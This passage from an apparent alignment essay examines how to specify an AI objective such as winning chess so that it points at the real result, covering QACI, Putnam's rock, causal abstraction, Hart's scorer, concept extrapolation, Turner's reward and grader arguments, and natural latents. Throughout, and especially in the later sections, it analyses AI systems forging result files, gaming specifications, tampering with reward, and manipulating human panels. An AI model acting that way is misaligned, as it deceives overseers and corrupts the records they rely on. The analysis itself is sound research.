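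### Finding a string of data in the world

Tamsin Leake's QACI proposal ("question-answer counterfactual interval") handles the decoder differently. A computer stores a question and, later, an answer, each as a string of bits. An AI system's objective depends on what the answer would have been if the question had been different. To define this mathematically, Leake needs to say where the two strings are in the physical world. In *QACI*, she wants a pointer that specifies a place, a time, and how the particles in a hard drive or memory chip carry the data.

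Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, do this by searching over pairs of programs. A reading program *f* takes the complete state of the world, ω, and splits it into the string *b* and everything else, τ. A writing program *g* takes a string and τ, and returns a complete state of the world. The pair has to satisfy

*f*(ω) = (*b*, τ), and *f*(*g*(*b*′, τ)) = (*b*′, τ) for every string *b*′ of the same length.

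The second condition, counterfactual replacement, is that one could put any other string in the same place, change nothing else, and read the new string back. A program that ignores the world and always reports *b* fails, because it would still report *b* after the replacement.

Many pairs pass, so Leake and Persson give each one a weight. Pairs get more weight if they are simple, if they run quickly, and if the altered worlds share much of their past with the real one. If several pairs share a description, such as how to read one laptop's memory, that description counts against their simplicity only once. The result is a weighted list of candidates, which Leake illustrates with a 40% chance that the data is here and a 25% chance that it is there.

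Simplicity can rule out false locations that pass the replacement test. Suppose an unrelated stretch of memory holds a string *c*, which is as long as *b*. A key can list which bits of *c* to flip to get *b*. A reading program that applies the key to that memory will output *b*, and a matching writing program will pass the replacement test perfectly. However, the key generally takes as many bits to write down as *b* contains, so if *b* is a long random string, the false location is far more complicated than the true one.

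The penalty gives short strings much less protection. In a plain text file, the word "win" takes only 24 bits, so a false location needs a key of at most 24 bits. A random file will contain the word about once in every 17 million positions without any key. QACI largely avoids this problem because its strings are very long. Leake and Persson provisionally set the signature that marks an answer at more than two billion bits. A designer who wanted to locate the result of a chess game this way would probably have to attach it to a long, unique string first.

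Leake is also concerned that an AI system could deliberately deceive, making its task easier by filling the future with fake questions and answers that are very easy to locate. Leake and Persson's definition therefore favours the state of the world closest in time that contains the string. This should help against copies that the system makes later, but the rule concerns when data appeared, and computation alone provides no reason for it.

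### The rock that plays chess

The key in the last example raises a small version of an old argument against defining anything by computation. *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, by Shagrir, discusses Putnam's 1988 claim that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of states and a rule for moving between them. A rock's exact physical state keeps changing, so we can pair its state at noon with the first state in an automaton's run, its state a second later with the next, and so on. Under this pairing, the rock has carried out the run. If we instead pair its states with the positions in a won game of chess, the rock would count as having won the game. Shagrir also mentions Searle's claim that the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar.

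If this is right, the world already runs every won game, so an objective over computations is trivially satisfied and the agent has nothing left to do.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that implementation requires much more than matching one sequence of states. The transitions between states must be reliable, and the system's causal structure must match every transition the automaton could make, including those that never happen. The rock matches only a single run, so nothing in it corresponds to what would have followed if Black had moved a different piece.

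*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited time every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a given program on a given input. Bishop used this to argue that computation can't explain conscious experience. Even if this argument succeeds, it doesn't show that the rock wins at chess. People use scores to find out how a game went, and they can't learn that from a score that would have been the same after any other game. So a designer can require counterfactual structure without a theory of consciousness.

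Others have tried to explain what is wrong with the pairing itself. Petroncini, in *Caio Petroncini's Shortform*, points out that engineers fix the relation between voltages and bits before a computer runs any program, whereas Putnam's pairing can be constructed only afterward, by someone who already knows the run. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* compares it to numbering the steps of a computation and claiming that the list 1, 2, 3… has performed it. All the computational work goes into constructing the pairing. The author proposes to separate real implementations from trivial ones by how much computational work the physical system saves.

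Chalmers's test excludes the rock by requiring counterfactual structure, but a system that passes may still implement several automata at once, which Shagrir treats as a remaining problem. For example, a computer that applies the rules of chess correctly to any position still does so if we swap the colours when interpreting its states, so that a win for Black counts as a win for White. This translation fails only at the starting position, so an objective about mated positions alone wouldn't exclude it or settle which player won.

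### Any algorithm in any network

Researchers who study neural networks now use a test similar to Chalmers's, called causal abstraction. They propose an algorithm that a network might be using, then try to match the algorithm's variables with parts of the network's internal state. Suppose a network reports whether a position is checkmate. The proposed algorithm might first compute whether the king is in check, then whether there is a legal move, and report mate if the king is in check and no legal move exists. To test this, a researcher runs the network on a mated position and on one where the king isn't in check. They copy the part that supposedly represents "in check" from the second run into the first. If the match is right, the network should now answer "not mate".

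The part to copy can be something other than a group of neurons. Researchers can first apply an alignment map *m*, which is any reversible transformation of a layer's activations, then swap some of the transformed values and apply *m*⁻¹ to convert the result back into neuron activations. The map serves as a decoder for the network's internal states. Most work uses linear maps, which amount to choosing new axes for the same space, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity.

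Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs it. The theorem covers swaps of values that the network or algorithm produces on some input. It has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
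- In every layer, there are internal states that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable its own place and leave at least one neuron in each layer unused.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. It gives each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate and stores everything else in coordinates the algorithm doesn't use. Because no information is lost, the current state always identifies the input or swap that produced it. The map can then send each swapped combination to an internal state from which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting, meaning that the map memorises the right answers instead of capturing a real pattern.

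The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers, the networks behind most language models, almost certainly preserve all the information about their input before training, if their numbers have unlimited precision. Outputs that no internal state can produce are possible in theory but seem rare in practice. The fifth assumption excludes networks that can't do the task, but the experiments suggest that this does little to limit the result either.

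In one experiment, a small network received four vectors and had to determine whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" were both true or both false. With linear maps, the match with an algorithm that computed both equalities became much worse in the network's third layer. With non-linear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer. Even when the network's weights were random, the most complicated map made its output match the algorithm's prediction after more than 80% of swaps. Another algorithm, which copied the first vector before computing the answer, stayed at around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their maps, so the theorem covers more algorithms than they managed to match in practice.

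They also tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm had a single internal variable for the order of the names. Only the two larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. The largest model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect match at every stage, including before training.

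These untrained networks couldn't name the recipient, so they can't have been using the algorithm to do it. They preserved the sentence, and the map did the remaining computation. The rock example has the same problem, but here the decoder passes a counterfactual test.

Kosoy and Appel's test gives a more sensible result here. Suppose an untrained network receives a chess position and keeps all the information about it. If we hold the position fixed and suppose that the mate-checking program had given the other answer, the network's internal state would not change. The bridge transform therefore leaves open the possibility that the program hasn't run. It can distinguish a system that has worked something out from one that only has the information needed to do so, because it varies the result of the calculation, whereas causal abstraction varies the input. The bridge transform can make this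 distinction only while the agent is uncertain about the answer.

### How to restrict the decoder

Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative unless we restrict the map by making assumptions about how networks encode information. If there is reason to think a network encodes a particular variable linearly, they suggest using linear maps. Otherwise, a researcher has to balance the map's accuracy against its complexity, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do so.

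The case for linear maps is partly empirical. In the largest language model, the linear match improved as the model learned the task and became nearly perfect only by the end of training, as it should in a good test. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that even they may do some of the task. Sutter and colleagues also cite evidence that language models represent days of the week in a circle and numbers on a helix, and the simplest linear maps may not suit these shapes. A restriction to linear maps also doesn't cover carriers such as chess sets and paper.

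Testing the decoder on new cases can be used more widely. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, the match was poor. A decoder that has memorised its answers will often fail like this, for much the same reason that Putnam's pairing can't predict the rock's next state. But in other experiments their maps generalised to new inputs, even on some untrained networks, so passing such a test isn't enough.

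QACI's preference for simple and fast programs limits how much work the decoder can do. This seems right in principle, since we want the result to come from the world. But legitimate decoders sometimes need to do some computation, as when a reader replays a game's list of moves to find out who won. An encrypted record also counts as a record, even though reading it takes a long key. The complexity of a program also depends on the programming language, which matters little for strings of billions of bits but could be decisive for a one-word result.

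Kosoy and Appel restrict the agent's hypotheses, which have to state what depends on what. They leave the decoder for the program's output unrestricted, because any dependence on the output counts. Under a strange enough hypothesis, a rock's temperature could depend on whether a chess position is mate, and under the transform the rock would then count as having run the program. They suggest giving simple hypotheses more weight, for the usual scientific reason that the world seems to follow simple laws. This is a better justification than a bare preference for simple codes, because evidence can count against a false hypothesis about the rock. They list finding a natural measure of simplicity for such hypotheses as an open problem.

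All these restrictions should give the same result for a wooden board, a text file or a working scoreboard, but they can give different results for an encrypted record, a one-word file or a code that an AI system has just invented. Computation alone doesn't determine how complicated a decoder is allowed to be, so a designer has to choose a limit, probably before seeing the carriers for which the choice will matter.

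## The view that the definition need not be complete in advance

A designer may not have to choose that limit in advance. Legislators pass laws without foreseeing every case, and people can want a good education without being able to define one. An incomplete definition might be enough if people can decide what a new encoding carries when it turns up. Or a trained system might pursue wins reliably with only a rough concept of a win, as long as it doesn't search for the strangest thing that fits the concept.

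### Cats and vehicles

In his 1945 paper *Verifiability*, Friedrich Waismann imagines a creature that passes the ordinary tests for being a cat but later grows gigantic, or comes back to life after dying. We could call it a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties, and the way people now use the word "cat" doesn't settle which. Waismann called this feature of words open texture, and described it as something like the possibility of vagueness. "Cat" isn't vague in everyday life, but it could become vague if we came across something unexpected. Margalit, in *Open Texture*, explains that Waismann was attacking verificationism, which held that a sentence has meaning only if it can be conclusively verified. Nobody can foresee every situation, so no set of rules can settle how to apply an empirical term in all of them.

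Ben-Yami, in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, objects that Waismann doesn't properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. The difference matters for scores. If the camera fails and nobody remembers whether Black resigned, the game has a result that people can't find out. If someone invents a new notation and nobody has decided whether it counts as a record of chess games, knowing every physical fact about it wouldn't settle the question, and people would have to decide.

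In chess, the open texture is in the decoder, not in the rules. Unforeseen cases can make it unclear whether "this lump of wood is White's king" is true, just as they can for "this is a cat".

H. L. A. Hart, in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of *The Concept of Law* (1961), applied the idea to legal rules. Suppose a town bans vehicles from its park. The ban plainly covers cars and buses, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart thinks legislators don't know all the facts that will arise and have partly undecided aims. The people who wrote the ban chose a quiet park over the convenience of motorists, but they hadn't thought of toy cars, so they hadn't weighed quiet against children's enjoyment of them. When someone brings a toy car to the park, an official has to choose between the two, and the choice makes the original aim more definite. Rules for interpreting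 the ban can reduce such doubts but can't remove them, since those rules also use general words.

A legislature could avoid later choices by permanently fixing the meaning of "vehicle", perhaps as anything with wheels and a motor. Hart calls this formalism, and objects that it settles future cases "in the dark", before anyone knows what is at stake in them. *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* therefore reads Hart's argument as mainly about policy, unlike Waismann's, which is about words. If this is right, a designer who managed to write a complete decoder might still be unwise to use it.

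But Hart doesn't recommend leaving everything open. Fixed rules work well where few circumstances would change our minds about a case, and sometimes this is true only because of a convention. People could drive on either side of the road, for example, but it is very important that the rule is clear. Scoring rules are similar, so we should expect most scores to need no ruling. Doubtful cases are rare in ordinary play because players rarely invent new ways to record a game, but an AI system that invents many could make such cases much more common.

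### A scorer whose ruling is final

Letting people settle doubtful cases does not make the score whatever they decide, as Hart shows in his discussion of an official scorer.

Many games have no official scorer. The players apply the scoring rule themselves and mostly agree. Suppose they appoint a scorer and make the scorer's rulings final. If the scorer records a run in cricket when the batsman never moved, that run counts towards the result, whatever the players think. In this sense the score is what the scorer says it is. But the scoring rule hasn't changed, and the scorer still has a duty to apply it, and can fail through an honest mistake, drunkenness or dishonesty. The players could add an appeal to a higher authority, but some authority must make the final ruling, and it can also be wrong.

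Hart contrasts this with a game called "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. People might even enjoy this game if the scorer's choices had some regularity, but it isn't cricket:

| | No official scorer | Scorer with final rulings | Scorer's discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a score correct | The scoring rule | The scoring rule | The scorer's choice |
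| Which score decides the result | The one the players agree on | The scorer's | The scorer's |
| What a player does in stating the score | Applies the rule | Applies the rule, unofficially | Predicts the scorer's choice |
| Whether the scorer can be wrong | No scorer | Yes | The question has no meaning |

We can tell cricket from a game of "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer records, because cricket's scoring rule has a core of settled meaning. The scorer has to make choices in doubtful cases but isn't free to depart from that core. So the official record is final, but it can be wrong about the score.

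The organisers might make the logging program's file the official record of the game at the wooden board. If the camera misread the last move, the file could contain "draw" after White had given checkmate. The tournament table would then show a draw, but the program would still have made a mistake. A designer who wants a system to win therefore has to choose whether it should aim at the official result or the result under the rules of chess. The two differ only when the record is wrong, and a system that aims at the official result has a reason to falsify the record in its favour.

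Hart adds that the players are still playing cricket if the scorer errs occasionally, but that they have started playing a different game, scorer's discretion, once the scorer ignores the rule most of the time and they accept it. A system that was supposed to win the game could therefore destroy it by often corrupting the official record.

Ronald Dworkin objected that Hart's theory gives judges "strong discretion" in doubtful cases, where a rule does not settle the answer. Shiner (2011), in *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, explains the objection with Dworkin's example of a lieutenant who sends a sergeant on patrol. If the order is to take the five most experienced men, the sergeant needs judgement but still has a standard to meet. If the order is to take any five men, the sergeant has strong discretion. Shiner replies that a court deciding a hard case is not like the sergeant with a free choice,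 because earlier decisions by courts of the same rank constrain it even though no superior has given it an order. Shiner also thinks Hart's own metaphors, such as "gaps" in the law, invited the criticism.

This dispute affects what a system should do before anyone has ruled on a new encoding. If existing practice constrains the answer, the system can try to work out the right ruling by reasoning as people would. If people have a free choice, it can only predict what they will choose. Hart thinks that in doubtful cases, a guarded prediction is often all a lawyer can usefully offer. But in settled cases, predictions about judges depend on judges treating the rules as standards. A system that treated every question about the score as a prediction of the scorer's ruling would from the start be playing Hart's game of "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is whatever the scorer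 chooses to apply.

### Having the system extend the concept or ask

In his work on concept extrapolation, Stuart Armstrong tries to give AI systems some of the skill that Hart expects of judges. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer Armstrong co-wrote, defines the term as the ability to take a concept, feature or goal from one context and extend it safely to a more general one. It calls the underlying problem model splintering, which happens when features or concepts shift as the world changes. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) gives the examples of extending "mass" to special relativity and deciding whether an unfamiliar combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog. The introduction to *Concept extrapolation key posts* explains that training data never cover enough cases, so a system will have to extrapolate whether or not its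 designers have planned for it.

A system trained on videos of happy people might infer that its goal is to make people happy, or that its goal is to produce more such videos. Armstrong concedes that the second goal fits the training better, but says the system will be safer if it allows that people may have meant the first, and pursues both. According to *What is Aligned AI / Stuart Armstrong working on?*, Armstrong's company planned to do this in two steps. The system would keep track of all the ways to extend its reward data that are consistent with its training, then pick a safe one. Asking people is a natural way to pick when the candidates conflict.

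Whether the system tampers can depend on how it combines the candidates. Suppose it doesn't know whether the score in the two-register machine from the discussion of de Blanc is A or B. An hour of honest play puts a 1 in both registers of one machine, while writing a 1 directly into B takes a minute. In an hour, the system can earn one point under each reading by playing, or 60 points under B and none under A by tampering with 60 machines. Tampering wins by 60 to 2 if the system adds the two scores, but honest play wins by 1 to 0 if it judges each plan by its lower score.

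Judging plans by the least favourable reading is safer, but it fails if the set includes readings that are too strange. For example, "only games that finished before today count" fits all of the system's past data. Under this reading no future action is worth anything, so every plan would score 0 and the system would have no reason to play. Someone has to exclude such readings without excluding the right one, which is a smaller version of the original problem.

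The initial test used photographs in which lions always appear in the desert and huskies in the snow. A classifier trained on them could learn to recognise either the animal or the background, and the aim is to produce both classifiers so that a person can choose between them. In November 2023 Armstrong also presented CoinRun, a simple video game, as an example of a system generalising better by more robustly doing what a human wants. An agent trained on levels where the coin is always at the far right may learn to run right instead of to get the coin. These tests address the real difficulty on a small scale. But the researchers knew both readings before they started, so success would not show that a method could find the right reading of a notation nobody had imagined.

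### Asking too late, or about the wrong thing

A system that asks people can still go wrong if it doesn't recognise that a case is new. Two candidate readings may match on everything the system has considered but differ on a consequence it has overlooked. By the time anyone notices, the system may have built many devices that use the disputed encoding.

Courts often rule late too. Hart points out that people may learn that they failed to meet a standard such as "reasonable care" only when a court rules after an accident. This is tolerable in law because courts can often order compensation, and their rulings guide people afterwards. Neither helps if the system has already done something irreversible. A designer could require the system to wait for a ruling before using any new encoding, but this would slow it down, and it might invent encodings faster than people could examine them.

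People may also base a ruling on a misleading sample. Suppose a system proposes a compact file format for chess games and shows ten files with the right results. A panel approves the format without learning that it turns certain draws into wins. By Hart's distinction, the panel's approval may be final for now, but it is mistaken about those draws because the rules of chess already settle them. The organisers can allow another panel to overturn it. Where no rule covers the case, people have less to appeal to, but they can still say they would have chosen differently if they had known the facts.

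None of this protects the panel from a system whose goal is a favourable ruling. Such a system would have a reason to choose which examples the panel sees, manipulating the panel's judgement instead of the scoreboard. The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner discusses in three essays whether a trained system would have such a goal.

### What a reward does to an agent

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that training an agent with rewards doesn't usually produce an agent that wants reward. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. For example, it would rather get the reward for eating pizza without eating any than eat pizza without getting the reward.

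Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. Each press updates the robot's network, making the decisions leading up to it more likely in similar situations. Those decisions were probably about trash, such as grabbing trash that comes into view. If the robot later learns what the button does, it could press the button itself. But its training strengthened decisions about trash, and Turner sees no reason for these to favour pressing the button. A robot that cares about putting trash away may even avoid the button, because pressing it would reinforce button-pressing and lead to less tidying.

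Turner accepts that training selects for reward, but argues that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects for reward, for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the most reward, but Turner argues that their conditions don't hold in the real world. If they did, such an algorithm would force a person to cross the world for cocaine once the drug was rewarding enough.

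This is a good argument against assuming that every trained system will want reward. But by the same reasoning, training selects equally for the result of the game and for the word on the hall screen.

The main objection is that the essay covers too few kinds of agent. Turner added a note in 2023 that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a network towards actions that earned reward and do not use a model of the world to plan. An agent that plans with such a model can predict that pressing the button would bring reward, even if it has never pressed it. Critics say that people plan this way at least some of the time, and that any highly capable AI system would too.

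In a later essay, Turner replies to a different challenge, that language models in 2025 often engaged in "reward hacking". Turner thinks the term covers two things. Reward optimization means trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the reward function. Specification gaming means finding an unintended way to produce outputs that earn more reward, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers to its tests. Turner argues that nearly all the observed cases are specification gaming, which the 2022 essay wasn't about. As evidence, Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually nudged a version of Claude towards modifying its own reward function. The model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

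Turner has also withdrawn one of the original arguments, which was that reward is unlikely to become one of an agent's main goals because those goals develop early in training, before the agent has a concept of reward. A language model is trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so it could already have thoughts about reward for that training to reinforce. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than in 2022, partly for this reason and partly because models may learn from their training text that smart AI systems seek reward. But Turner still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously. A published result would refute this prediction if it showed that a system from standard training tampered with its reward signal and chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time, across a diverse range of tasks.

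The distinction seems right, and an experiment with a 2024 model is only modest evidence about later models. But specification gaming is already a problem for an objective about scores. A program that contains the answers to its tests passes them without doing what they were meant to check, whether or not the system that wrote it cares about reward.

### Two children and a grader

*Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (Turner and Baker, 2022) criticises a common design in which one part of a system, the actor, proposes plans and another, the grader, evaluates them. It compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about working hard. The other, "evaluation-child", cares only about plans that the mother would evaluate as working hard, and chooses them using a mental model of her.

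At first the children behave alike. Then evaluation-child notices that the mother rates plans involving the gym teacher too highly because she has a crush on the teacher. Evaluation-child starts spending more time near the gym. A much more intelligent evaluation-child might find a strange sequence of scribbles that makes the model of the mother return a score of ten million. The child who cares about working hard has no reason to look for those scribbles, because they don't involve any work.

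Evaluation-child is playing scorer's discretion, with the mother as scorer. In a restatement of the argument, Turner rejects designing agents to aim at human approval when they have a wide range of possible actions. Asking people about new encodings is therefore compatible with Turner's argument only if the system uses their answers to find out or settle what counts as a win, and doesn't aim for a favourable answer.

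The problem gets worse as the actor considers more plans. Suppose many plans are equally good, and the grader's error on each follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the actor picks the highest-rated of 10 plans, the grader will overrate that plan by about 1.5 on average. With 1,000 plans, this rises to about 3.2. This effect is called the optimizer's curse. Real graders may also have rare errors much larger than a normal distribution would predict. Turner and Baker note that the grader need not be a physical device the actor could tamper with, since a formula in the agent's own planning can also have errors to exploit. They also think a simple goal doesn't help. In their example of tic-tac-toe, a precise rule for who has won still leaves plenty of room for error in judging which real-world plans lead to a win.

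One repair they consider is to improve the grader along with the actor, but the actor can still design plans to fool it. Another is to choose at random among all plans rated above a threshold, but many of these may also be bad plans that fool the grader. A third, quantilization, requires someone to find a distribution of plans in which most of the best-rated ones are actually good.

### Candy, diamonds and rough concepts

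Turner's sequel, *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences*, proposes an alternative. Turner uses "values" to mean influences on decisions, also called shards, that become active in particular situations. A person who values candy may have thousands of small habits, such as reaching for candy when they see it or planning to get some when hungry. They would still value candy if they lost one of these habits, but not if "flower" replaced "candy" in all of them. Two people with slightly different concepts of candy can both eat plenty of it.

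On this account, it is a mistake to ask what would happen if someone maximised their candy value. That value is part of how the person makes decisions, and it may not assign scores that anyone could maximise. The input that activates it most strongly might be something strange other than candy, but the person isn't looking for that input. Turner says that values steer the search for plans and are not its target.

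An agent that can think about its own thinking has a further protection. Suppose an agent that values diamonds can either improve its methods for making them or imagine a superintelligence that would talk it into a worthless plan. It can predict that imagining the superintelligence won't lead to many diamonds, so it works on its methods. Similarly, a chess system whose goal is to win has a reason to avoid anything that would confuse it about what a win is.

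Critics reply that the agent makes this judgement with its own concept, so what the designer regards as a trick may look to the agent like a clever new way to make diamonds. They add that giving an agent exactly the right values is as unrealistic as building a perfect grader. Turner answers that values don't need to be exact. A student who cares a little more about grades and one who cares a little more about learning will both probably do well at school. A small flaw in a grader is more dangerous, because the actor is trying to find it.

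That seems right about deliberate searches for flaws. But a capable planner could come to compare plans by how well they score, even if nobody designed it to. The sketch of a planning program at the end of Turner's essay already does this to some extent. It starts with an empty plan, generates five changes at a time, and keeps those predicted to lead to more diamonds, until it finds no more improvements. Turner calls the sketch preliminary, and a program like this might consider only sensible plans because its suggestions come from a model of sensible plans. If its successors generate millions of suggestions with more variety, the optimizer's curse will grow stronger. Turner replies that a reflective agent would foresee this and restrict its own search.

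An agent can do that only for errors it would recognise as errors. If its concept of a win is slightly too broad and already includes some odd notation, the agent may come across that notation while looking for a more efficient way to store its games, and use it in good faith. This can happen without the agent fooling itself or searching through millions of plans.

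## Three new encodings, judged by each view

A system that adopts an odd notation in good faith can leave the same marks on a disk as one that adopts it to cheat, so a designer needs a way to judge what the marks represent. In the game at the wooden board, the AI system has just lost as White. It then overwrites the file with "win" (the forged record), sets up a won position on another board (the spare copy), or adopts a reading rule under which the lost position represents a won one (the new code). No proponent of the five views has written about this game, but some have judged cases similar enough that their verdicts apply here, and we can infer the other verdicts from the views' definitions.

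### The forged record

Let *S* be the result of the game, which we assume is a win or a loss with equal chance. The move record determines *S*. The logging program writes the result to a file *F*, which drives the hall screen, *D*₁, and the web scoreboard, *D*₂. H(*S* | *D*₁) is the average uncertainty about the result, in bits, that remains after someone reads *D*₁. As long as *F* records the true result, H(*S* | *D*₁) is zero.

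Suppose the agent turns a tenth of its losses into recorded wins. *D*₁ then reads "loss" after 45% of games, always correctly, and "win" after the other 55%, because 50% of games are real wins and 5% are forged. One "win" reading in eleven is therefore false, which leaves about 0.44 bits of uncertainty whenever the screen shows "win". The average over all games is 0.55 × 0.44, or about 0.24 bits. If the agent forges every loss, the screen always reads "win" and spectators are left with the full 1 bit of uncertainty.

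| Share of losses forged | How often *D*₁ reads "win" | Bits of uncertainty about *S* given *D*₁ | Bits of uncertainty about *F* given *D*₁ | Bits of uncertainty about *F* given the move record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 50.5% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 55% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.23 |
| All | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

*F* is a natural latent over the two displays in every row. We can tell what the file contains from either display, and once we know that, one display doesn't help predict the other. This holds however many of the wins are false, although in the last row *F* carries no information because it never changes. An agent that understood the displays perfectly could treat *F* as the score and raise it by forging.

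The result is also a natural latent, but over different things, such as the move record and the notes of a spectator who watched the board. Wentworth and Lorell's theorems apply equally to both variables. The theorems assume that the agents already agree on how to divide what they observe into parts, and in this example that division determines whether forging counts as success.

Taking one part from each side, the move record and *D*₁, doesn't settle whether the latent is the result *S* or the file *F*. The two are the same variable as long as the file is accurate. Once the agent forges a tenth of its losses at random, we can no longer read *S* exactly from the screen or *F* exactly from the moves. Both still satisfy mediation perfectly, with redundancy errors of 0.24 bits for *S* and 0.23 bits for *F*, so they are almost equally good as approximate natural latents.

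A designer can't avoid this by insisting on an exact natural latent. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (June 2026) describes a test that Gács and Körner published in 1973. We draw a line between each move record and each screen reading that can occur with it. A variable that can be computed with certainty from either the record or the screen must have the same value at both ends of each line. With an honest file, the lines form two separate groups, one for wins and one for losses. If even one forgery is possible, a line connects a lost game to the word "win" and joins the groups, so the move record and the screen no longer have any informative variable exactly in common.

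The post's numerical example starts with two identical random bits and replaces one of them with a fresh random bit 1% of the time. The exactly shared part falls from 1 bit to 0, although each bit still provides 0.955 bits of information about the other. In reply to a reader, the author gave an everyday example of two cameras in a room with an elephant, one showing its front and the other its back. Each picture is good evidence about the other, but many back views are compatible with any front view, so no informative feature can be determined with certainty from either picture alone. A variable that explained the whole connection between the pictures might need to include the elephant's exact position, with details that neither camera shows.

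The designer therefore has to allow some error, and an agent can hide forgeries within whatever the designer allows. The agent that forges a tenth of its losses would pass if the limit were a quarter of a bit.

The causal view gives the clearest verdict, which is that a "win" the agent typed is tampering. Everitt and colleagues likewise count fake diamonds in an agent's view as tampering, and ARC wants to reject footage that a thief has faked. But this view also depends on the choice of observations. If they are the two displays, their latest common cause is the file.

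Hart's example of the official scorer fits this case almost exactly, because a record can be final and still be wrong. A system that forges the record has achieved the official result but not the result under the rules of chess. On the computational view, typing a word doesn't run a game of chess, so forging the record gains nothing under the chess version of the glider objective in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*.

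The sceptical argument in *The Pointers Problem* leads to the same verdict, as long as there is a true result for the file to misstate. The rules seem to provide one for an ordinary chess game. An extreme sceptic could reply that this result exists only in the designer's model, and that a system that models the file and its voltages has no reason to consider the word "win" false.

### When forgery becomes common

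In the worked example, only how often the agent forges changes from one row of the table to the next, while everyone's concepts stay the same. This change is enough to make the result an excellent natural latent over the move record and the screen, a mediocre one, or none at all, because a natural latent depends on a probability distribution as well as on a choice of parts.

Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (June 2024) contains an extreme example of this dependence. A channel takes a million random bits, *X*₁, as input and outputs a million bits, *X*₂. If the channel works, *X*₂ is a copy of *X*₁. If it is broken, *X*₂ is random and independent of *X*₁. One agent, P, assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion, to the channel being broken, while another agent, Q, assigns the same probability to its working.

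For P, *X*₁ is very nearly a natural latent. It satisfies mediation exactly, and either end is enough to recover it unless the channel is broken. The error from that exception is about 2⁻⁵⁰ × 1,000,000 bits, less than a billionth of a bit. For Q, the two ends are almost independent, so the natural latent is a constant, with an equally small error.

One agent's latent therefore contains a million bits and the other's contains none. But the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits in either direction, because 50 bits of evidence would be enough to convert either agent to the other's opinion. Wentworth and Lorell had hoped to prove that agents who nearly agree in their predictions must have nearly equivalent natural latents. The example rules that out if agreement is measured by this divergence. With longer strings, the difference between the latents can be exponentially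 larger than the divergence.

They consider three responses:

- The divergence may be the wrong measure, since P and Q intuitively have very different beliefs. Wentworth and Lorell are reluctant to give it up because it fits the thermodynamic methods they hope to use later.
- They could require agents to use a particular natural latent, which they construct by resampling each observed part given the others. In the example, P's and Q's resampled latents still differ by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the channel. In July 2024 they added a proof that this construction always gives some bound. It gets worse as the number of observed parts grows, and they call it mediocre.
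- They could define natural latents over a single true distribution, which both agents are trying to learn.

Several commenters doubted that anything had gone wrong. One pointed out that a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can change how neuroscientists think about the whole brain, so we should expect a little information to sometimes change someone's concepts. Another expected sudden changes at phase transitions, but hoped that such points would be rare. Someone also suggested that a realistic agent would keep two models, one for "works" and one for "broken", each with its own latents, and try to find out which was true, rather than derive one set of latents from a blend of the two. And two systems trained on slightly different data may not differ in anything like the way that P and Q do.

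*Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* (October 2024) still calls tiny mixtures the main remaining loophole in the argument. It adds that the two agents could in principle resolve their difference by experiment, because they make different predictions.

These are good replies if the agents are observing a world that neither of them controls, but an agent that can forge records changes the world that everyone is observing. Suppose everybody, including the agent, knows that the file is wrong in one game out of 2⁵⁰. There is then an almost perfect natural latent over the move record and the screen. If the agent starts to forge every loss, and everybody learns this too, the negligible case becomes common and the natural latent over the same two things becomes empty. Nobody disagreed about any prediction at either time, so an experiment had no disagreement to resolve.

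One commenter makes a suggestion that seems particularly useful here, which is that a measure of distance between models should take interventions into account, so that models are close when they lead to similar actions. Two models might give the same predictions for every game so far but differ on what would happen if someone overwrote the file. The usual divergence would treat them as identical until someone did, while a measure based on interventions could separate them beforehand.

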